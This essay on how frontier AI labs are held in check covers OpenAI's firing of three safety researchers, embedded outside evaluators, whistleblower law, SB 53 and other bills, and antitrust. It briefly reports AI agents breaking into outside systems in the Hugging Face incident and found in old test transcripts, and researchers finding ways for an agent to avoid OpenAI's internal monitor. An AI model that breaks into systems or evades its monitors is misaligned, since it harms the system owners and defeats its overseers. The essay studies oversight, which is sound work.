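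Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only when it searched old test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure, so even honest leaders apparently could not have told its directors earlier. Better monitoring can fix such delays, but it would not have helped with the wiki, because OpenAI seems to have known about it and said nothing publicly.

Outsiders can improve the monitoring too. In October METR reported that one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

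Some people inside OpenAI had raised warnings before the hacking began, and The New York Times reported that executives dismissed them. This is troubling, but hard to weigh without knowing how many other warnings proved unfounded. The executives' reasons at the time would be better evidence of their judgement than the fact that they were wrong.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo arguing that the company protected its secrets poorly against espionage, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reports his claim that the personnel department gave him an official warning for sharing it. OpenAI later dismissed him. If his account of the warning is accurate, the company punished an employee for giving directors information they needed.

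### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around 1 October. Two days earlier it had signed the Joint Commitment, promising an outside auditor. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it independently. Wang was a programme manager.

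OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not say what they were (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

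The researchers replied on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two advisory groups. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also described a different situation:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation as it went along, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
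- Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that monitors can look for signs of misbehaviour in it. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. According to Koch, he was told that he had talked too much to outside safety groups.
- Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. She said she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. When she later opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

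Nobody seriously disputes that Korbak and Balesni communicated with outside organisations about their work, and Wang acknowledges opening an email not meant for her. But OpenAI has not confirmed that these were the violations it meant. Nobody has shown publicly what information the three shared, which rule it broke, or whether colleagues who did similar things kept their jobs. Nolan cited a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could give the company a real security reason for dismissing them. The researchers deny leaking to The Information, a news site that had reported on a design that would make OpenAI's models harder to monitor.

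Korbak's work with METR makes retaliation look plausible, but it would also have given him more opportunities than most employees to break a rule about outsiders. His role therefore does little to show which explanation is right. A written rule and a dated record of what he sent would be much better evidence. OpenAI could show them privately to an independent reviewer, who could then announce a conclusion.

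The dismissals could frighten other staff even if OpenAI was right to make them. Suppose ten employees know about a hidden problem, and each independently has a 30% chance of telling the board. The chance that at least one does is 97%. If the dismissals cut each employee's chance to 5%, the board has only a 40% chance of hearing about the problem. If just two people know, the chance falls from 51% to about 10%. Clear rules would reduce this fear, because staff who know what they may share have less reason to keep quiet about it. The researchers asked OpenAI for such rules.

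### The exit agreements of 2024

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had earned, in some cases worth millions of dollars. Altman said that in May 2024 OpenAI removed the clauses that required silence and those that let it take back equity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

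The evidence was much better in that dispute than in 2026. People could read the agreements, so they could dispute why OpenAI had used them but not that it had. The agreements also affected people when they had the least to fear from their employer and might have spoken most freely.

In June 2024 current and former staff of several labs published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked companies to drop agreements that bar criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI's removal of such clauses met part of the first request, but its researchers still faced limits on publishing. Miles Brundage, a senior adviser who left OpenAI later that year, gave those limits as one of his reasons, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official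 Steps Down Abruptly*.

### Access like an employee's

Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees. On 12 September Altman called "employee-like access" a great idea and said OpenAI would provide it too. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for outside evaluations, which included time for the company to fix problems before evaluators published them (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

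OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, disclosed its terms in unusual detail. It gets six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the main conditions:

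- OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information from the report.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit receives the full findings, and Transluce can take a dispute to it directly.

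Transluce said this was "not comparable" to employee-level access. The restriction on internal models matters most to the public because a lab's newest and most capable systems are often unreleased. Transluce can inform the directors about those models, but not the public. Informing the directors is still useful because the committee can halt a release and would otherwise rely mainly on OpenAI's own staff.

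Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models undermine human control. They must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

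Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said employees help an evaluator find blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with evaluators to deepen.

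Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and thought the evaluators were well chosen, but concluded that it fell short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the Joint Commitment, which requires less, and did not mention what Altman had said. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role, which is mainly to help OpenAI's researchers understand their models, looked more like contract work than an outside check.

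The three dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR. Instead, METR is to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. But no one has announced a contract that would prevent OpenAI from letting outside access expire. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes one reason to be lenient, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient.

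METR has continued to review parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports. For the February report's section on automated research, METR (2026) published both its original review and an update that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. It published another review in October, and in November an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which NPR said had prompted calls for regulation. These reviews gave the public information it would otherwise have lacked, but they don't show that evaluators now have the continuing, employee-level access Amodei promised.

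### What whistleblower law protects

Korbak's case shows a gap between what a lab may ask its staff to do and what the law protects. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, explained that California protects employees who report wrongdoing to the government, to law enforcement or within their company, but not those who tell private groups or the press. In comments that Nolan quoted, Bullock said the law probably should not cover disclosures to outside safety organisations, and declined to judge the dismissals without knowing what the three had shared.

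California's SB 53 adds protection for employees who assess or manage the most serious AI risks. It also makes large developers provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns about those risks. European Union law goes further in one respect, since it can protect someone who goes public after official channels have failed to act. But it covers only breaches of EU law, and a lab can alarm its staff without breaking any law. When Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, for instance, an unhappy employee would have had little to report.

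Legal protection also comes late. An employee fired for speaking up may have to sue, and the employer can usually point to some other reason for the dismissal. One remedy would be to let staff speak freely to approved evaluators who have a legal duty to keep trade secrets. Someone in Korbak's position would then not have to guess which conversations were safe, and employees would not gain a right to hand documents to any group they trusted.

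### Staff as a check in their own right

Top researchers have an advantage over other potential whistleblowers because their employers badly need them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers had reached hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI employees told her they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting some state bills. Greg Brockman also dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that researchers had criticised. The staff may be claiming too much credit, since OpenAI said its policies followed from what it saw in its technology, and executives also had political reasons to change course.

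The largest collective effort was "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026. Its signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development deliberately if necessary. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories from frontier labs, and the three dismissed researchers said 394 people from OpenAI had signed.

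Outsiders can learn from the letter that many people who build these systems want the option of slowing down, which they could not learn from company statements. The letter is weaker evidence that staff would restrain their own leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so signing did not require anyone to defy an employer, and the signatories asked governments to act rather than asking any lab to stop alone. A harder test would be whether hundreds of employees would threaten to resign over a profitable release.

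OpenAI's staff did threaten to quit in 2023, but they did so to bring Altman back. The dismissed researchers end their letter by recalling that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan from that revolt. Employees can refuse to work, which no outside evaluator can do, but they may again use that power to support a leader. They are better suited to providing information for other checks than to replacing those checks.

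### Who should decide what stays secret

Labs have good reasons to keep some things secret. A detailed account of how a model escaped its restrictions could help someone repeat the attack, and a company may need time to warn victims and repair its systems. Plans for a new model are very valuable to competitors. Not every gap in disclosure is a safety problem. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI no credit for naming the main sources of its licensed data, but a director can judge whether a release is dangerous without the public knowing those names.

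A company can address these security concerns without keeping an incident from everyone. It can tell the public that something happened, give the technical details to an official or a trusted evaluator, and publish more after it has fixed the problem. Security concerns also don't justify having a communications department approve an evaluator's post, as OpenAI's did with METR's in June.

Apollo's agreement says OpenAI can remove confidential information but cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The same sentence can be both confidential and unfavourable. For example, a description of a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring might help an attacker and embarrass an executive. The executive should not make the final decision about publishing it, and neither should the evaluator, who would suffer little of the harm if publication helped a criminal.

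The nonprofit's safety committee is better placed to rule on disputed deletions, because it can see the unredacted text and belongs to a body with a legal duty to the public. It could publish how many deletions it upheld. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, and they too may want to avoid bad publicity. For serious incidents, a public official who can demand the records is a safer choice. California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the time of the dismissals, and the company can't refuse a subpoena the way it can refuse an evaluator's request for more access.

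## Binding the companies by law

A lab can choose its auditors and evaluators, but it cannot choose or dismiss the official who enforces a law. California's attorney general, for example, did not need OpenAI's consent to send it a subpoena. A statute also applies to every company that fits its definition, so a lab that takes an expensive precaution does not have to lose customers to a competitor that never promised to take it. By contrast, OpenAI's memorandum with California is enforceable but binds only OpenAI, because the state's leverage came from its supervision of OpenAI's nonprofit. A court can also penalize a breach even if staff, customers and investors have forgiven it.

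### How SB 53 makes a policy enforceable

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, shows how a legislature can make a company's own safety policy enforceable without writing the policy itself. The full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It works in four steps:

1. The law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers of such models that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.
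2. Each of these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the company's internal use of its models.
3. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.
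4. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

The words "comply with" make the policy binding. If a company's framework promises that outsiders will test each model for its ability to help make biological weapons, skipping a test would now break the law, even though the law itself has no rule about such tests. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether the company's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026. SB 53 had taken effect the month before, so the attorney general could have asked a court to decide.

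The $1 million fine is only about 12 minutes of revenue at Anthropic's average rate of sales in the first nine months of 2026. But company law may add to the deterrent, because stockholders can sue directors who knowingly break the law for profit, even if the fine is small. A board willing to pay $1 million to release a model early may be less willing to leave a written record of that decision.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give officials and directors information they might not otherwise get. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. At least quarterly, they must also tell officers and directors about concerns that safety staff raise through the anonymous internal channel, except for any officer or director the complaint accuses. In 2023, OpenAI's board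 had to rely on a secret memo and a disappearing email for this kind of information. If a safety employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

### What the law leaves to the company

Under SB 53, each company defines its own danger thresholds, decides what to do when a model reaches them and describes how it uses outside assessors. The law does not set a level of danger at which a company must stop. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore legally remove a promise to pause before having to keep it.

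A company can also keep its most demanding promises out of the legally binding document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. This is a reasonable way to let a company aim higher than the law requires, but readers have to check which document contains a promise to know whether anyone can enforce it.

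The duty to report incidents is narrow too. A developer must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it depends on how one reads that exception.

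The computing threshold may be the law's largest gap. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. If those models also fall below the threshold under the law's counting method, its duties do not apply to them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, had warned that better algorithms make such thresholds less effective, and argued for using computing power only as a first screen, followed by tests of what a model can do. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definition of the models it covers.

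### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Like California's law, it requires them to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, the same as California's limit for each violation. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law, her office said later violations could bring fines of up to $3 million.

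Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It also takes effect at the start of 2027, but from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), no other state had required this. Audits fill an important gap in California's approach, because an attorney general cannot enforce a framework without learning that the company has broken it. Their value will depend on what auditors may inspect and on how easily a company can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

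Members of Congress have proposed letting the government block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model, although it would not set binding federal safety standards.
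- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of the measures would start only after 18 months.

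Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but to enact a law binding AI labs they would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, thought the threat of a veto could push Congress towards the lighter rules he favours.

### Leaders who ask to be bound

Some of the people these bills would restrain have asked for similar laws. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down, because AI was speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do if they were more capable. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier lab, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress,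 and that democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Of these proposals, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk backed the call the same day. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, dissented.

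On 30 November Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, instead of waiting until its release.
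- A government agency, or a tester it licenses, would examine frontier models. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days.
- An agency would stop companies from training or releasing models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

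Amodei still opposes a general pause, considering it neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic adopted a waiting period of only 14 days. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) took the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of investor pressure on AI labs. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

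A leader who thinks 60 days is right but waits only 14 may still be sincere. Suppose two labs each choose whether to wait or race. The table gives invented values for one lab, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Competitor waits | Competitor races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab waits | 8 | 1 |
| This lab races | 10 | 4 |

Racing is better for the lab whether its competitor waits (10 rather than 8) or races (4 rather than 1). Both labs therefore race and get 4 each, although each would get 8 if both waited. If a law imposed a penalty of 5 on every lab that raced, the bottom row would fall to 5 and −1, and waiting would be better in both columns. A leader facing these payoffs could race today and sincerely campaign for the law.

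The argument works only if the leader prefers a world where everyone waits to one where everyone races. A lab that expected to win might value the race at 9 instead of 4, and the law would then leave it worse off. The argument also depends on someone enforcing the law. OpenAI's essay on shared limits for superintelligence, published hours after Amodei's, named no government role and no means of enforcement, according to Parekh. Without enforcement, the numbers in the table would stay the same, and each lab would have the same reason to race.

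### The lobbying record

A company risks little by asking for a law while the president opposes it. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI. Companies' actions when a particular bill was close to passing are better evidence of what they want.

Altman's record is the least consistent. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models and be able to revoke the licences. The next year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the stricter Californian predecessor to SB 53, arguing that it would slow innovation and that such rules should be federal. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", according to The Washington Post. That August, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies that had joined federal or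 European arrangements as complying with California's rules. OpenAI has since supported some state bills. But in 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

Anthropic has been friendlier to regulation. It endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it, and Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI. His November proposal would make federal law a minimum that states could exceed, which a company trying to escape strict state rules would be unlikely to want.

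But Anthropic also asked for changes to SB 1047 in July 2024, including one that would have stopped the state from punishing a company for poor safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. Legislators accepted much of what it asked for, and Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Two years later he was calling for a government that could stop a training run before anything had gone wrong. He may well have changed his mind for good reasons. In his September essay he wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Still, the change makes his present view a poor guide to what Anthropic will support when a bill threatens one of its own models.

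Musk is a partial exception to the idea that companies resist bills that are about to pass. He supported SB 1047 when Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. But his company xAI later missed the deadline for its own voluntary framework by six months, so even supporting a real bill does not guarantee careful conduct.

The federal proposals are a better test of the companies than another essay would be. A company could, for instance, endorse the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, which would cost it money if its agents broke into someone's systems again.

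### Why competitors cannot simply make a contract

American antitrust law is an obstacle to a contract among labs to wait, even if every lab would prefer that all of them did. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to delay their products risk breaking it. Customers who prove a violation can recover three times their losses.

A good motive may not make an agreement to limit competition legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the engineers could not replace that judgement with their own. AI companies can probably agree legally on how to test a model,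 since technical standards often help customers. An agreement on how fast to improve models would be much riskier legally, which is presumably why Amodei described some forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and asked for government support.

The risk became concrete on 18 September, within a week of his essay, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

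The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement, and several executives' praise for the same essay is weak evidence of one. Competitors may also jointly ask the government for a law that restrains them all, a right the Supreme Court recognised in 1961. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from discussing how a slowdown would work. The Joint Commitment, under which six competitors meet regularly to update safety standards, could raise similar questions if they started discussing timing instead of testing.

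Congress could exempt talks about the pace of research from antitrust law, but executives who meet for those talks could also discuss prices. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. A statute that imposes a waiting period avoids the problem, because each company obeys the government and needs no promise from its competitors.

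### Rules written for the companies that want them

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out new competitors.

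Fixed costs are one way this happens. If complying with a law costs $50 million a year, that is about 0.1% of Anthropic's sales at their 2026 rate, but 10% for a company with $500 million in sales. Amodei's plan and the state laws partly avoid this by exempting companies that are small or far from the frontier. Three advocacy groups officially sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis, so the labs did not simply write the bill for themselves.

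A company could still capture the rules in subtler ways. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. A rule that slows everyone equally can preserve the leader's position, and a company that helps define a capability threshold may know how to stay just below it. The waiting period doesn't fit this concern well, though, because it would restrict whichever company built a stronger model first while the others caught up.

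Karpf did not conclude that the government should leave AI alone, and neither did Noah (2026). In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah thought Trump foolish to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Sacks's charge is therefore a better argument about who should write the rules than about whether to have any. Legislators can accept an AI company's evidence about the dangers while letting people who own no shares in the company set the thresholds.

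### Laws that stop at the border

Even a well-designed American law would not bind a laboratory in China. The physicist Steven Koonin made the most developed version of this objection in *Regulating AI Development* (June 2026), where he compared AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants and uranium, but the computers that train a dangerous model look like those that forecast the weather, and anyone who has the finished weights can copy them in seconds. He expected governments to break an international agreement once it hurt their interests, because AI brings military advantages. He also thought voters would tire of restraint, since it would delay better medicines and other benefits.

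Koonin applied the argument to bank supervision, which Amodei cited three months later as a precedent for his embedded evaluators. Banks submit to supervisors because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI lab that found its supervisor intolerable could move abroad or publish its models.

This threat is weaker for today's leading labs than Koonin suggests. Anthropic could not easily move its computing contracts abroad. It also sells to American customers, and a government can regulate what companies sell in its market wherever they are based, as the European Union does with American labs. But Kaplan's disclosure about training supports Koonin's point about verification. If developers can build frontier models with less computing than outsiders estimated, hidden projects will be harder to find.

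The objection applies more to waiting periods than to rules that make an American company follow its own framework, which do not depend on what China does. A waiting period uses up part of the American lead, which Parekh, summarising Amodei, put at rarely more than six to twelve months. If each wait delayed progress by 30 days, the waits for six successive models would use up a six-month lead. Koonin himself supports requiring labs to keep detailed safety records that a government body can inspect, and would let that body demand safeguards, but he opposes slowing Western companies while others continue.

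Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thought that making AI safe would need a slowdown of many years, which the United States could not sustain alone. He wanted to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The disagreement is largely about whether such a deal is possible, which a domestic law cannot settle.

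### Who restrains the government

On 10 June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing and a government with the power to stop dangerous models. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic withdrew the models altogether for 19 days.

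The June order was a binding check that took effect at once and that Anthropic could not waive. But De Mooy found no published criteria for the decision and no defined way for Anthropic to get the models back. Businesses, hospitals and universities that relied on them lost a supplier without warning. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused its terms. No evidence shows that this dispute caused the order, but outsiders could not rule it out because officials never explained the danger.

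The government's wider system for reviewing new models has the same defect. Trump's executive order that month asked companies to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release, but the White House kept the details secret. By August roughly 100 organisations had received early access to restricted models, under criteria that nobody outside had seen. Such a system gives companies a reason to please the officials who run it, even on matters unrelated to safety.

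De Mooy accepted that the government should be able to review dangerous models. She wanted it to publish the abilities that trigger a review, give written reasons for restricting a model and let the developer appeal to a different authority. Officials could publish the thresholds and keep their test methods secret, as they have long done with export controls on encryption. In the November plan, Amodei also asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions.

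De Mooy would also let a company release its model if the review period ended without a decision. This would protect developers from a slow or vindictive official, but a dangerous model could go on sale because the testers ran out of time. Schiff's bill would instead bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the government approved it.
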